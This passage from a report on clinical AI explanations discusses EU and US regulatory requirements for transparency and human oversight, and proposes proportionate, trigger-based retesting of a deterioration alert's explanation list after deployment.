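In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 early studies against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI, partly because many of them came out before the guideline. The reviewers also took patients' consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation, so they may have included studies in which no clinician used the AI's output.

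### What EU and US rules require

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes most clinical AI as high-risk. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) explains that Article 13 requires instructions for use covering the system's performance, known risks and technical capabilities for explaining its output. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

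The Act names over-reliance as a risk but doesn't require anyone to measure how often it occurs or to compare decisions made with and without an explanation. Because post-market monitoring has to cover the oversight requirements, a regulator could reasonably ask for data on reliance, but a provider could argue that training and a warning in the manual are enough.

*Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act leaves unclear how hospitals should oversee systems that change. The paper also notes that Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, may not require an explanation of how the AI works. The right applies only to certain listed uses, such as emergency triage, so it does not cover every medical device.

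These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to Hekler and Buettner, the draft strengthens expectations for monitoring after launch but treats transparency and explainability as important, not mandatory. FDA guidance is not binding. Neither the draft nor the EU Act requires developers to measure an explanation's effect on users.

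Explanations can determine whether the FDA regulates a product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a device. One condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Developers do not have to run an experiment to show that clinicians do review the basis or catch errors by doing so.

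If a product's legal status or approved use depends on its explanation, a hospital that randomly withholds the explanation from half its staff for a study may be using the product outside those terms. The hospital should check with the manufacturer and the regulator before the study starts.

### Retesting at a reasonable cost

Six stages and continued monitoring may seem unrealistic when most products do not get even one randomised trial. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 22 of which had been through one. Raz and colleagues report that organisations almost always avoid retraining or revalidating a system after deployment because of the cost and paperwork of reassessment. Clinicians compensate by using the system selectively. Raz and colleagues give no figures for the cost, but the incentive to avoid reassessment is plausible, because a hospital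 pays for a test immediately and may never see the errors it prevents.

The staff time that testing takes is a good reason not to repeat everything on a fixed schedule. If the list saves one unit ten hours of unnecessary reviews a year, an hour-long session for 70 nurses would take seven times as many hours as the list saves in that year. If 20 similar units use the same alert and share the results, the session would take about a third of the time the list saves across all of them. A hospital that lacks the resources to test the list and can't share the testing with others can show the score alone, unless the law or the product's conditions of use require the list.

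The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm an error could cause, how easily staff could notice it and how many patients it could affect. An explanation for bed allocation might need only technical checks and a few prototype sessions. The deterioration alert needs all six stages, and so would a system that recommends drug doses. Software can collect much of the routine data, including response times, dismissals and the share of the risk that the list covers.

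After launch, specific events can trigger specific tests.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Technical checks, a short silent run and simulated cases |
| Developers change the explanation method or its reference group | Technical checks, prototype sessions and simulated cases |
| The display moves to phones, or a new rule changes how staff respond | Prototype sessions and a supervised launch |
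| A new unit or patient group starts to use the alert | A silent run and a supervised launch |
| The list covers less than half of the added risk in over 10% of a month's alerts | Technical checks and an override review |
| Acceptance of wrong alerts over four months rises by 15 points | An override review, then simulated cases |
| The list may have contributed to serious harm | Withdraw the list during an investigation |
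| A year passes without any other trigger | Simulated cases and an unaided test |

Developers can plan some of this with regulators. Raz and colleagues describe FDA guidance that may let a developer update AI software without new approval each time, under a change control plan agreed in advance. The plan could specify which explanation tests to repeat after each type of update, although developers aren't required to include them.

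Triggers depend on someone noticing the event. A vendor might update the software without telling the hospital that the explanations have changed, so the purchase contract should require the vendor to give notice of such changes and access to the old version for comparison. The hospital also needs to name a person who can switch the list off. The annual test covers changes too gradual to set off the other triggers, such as nurses spending a little less time on the list each month.
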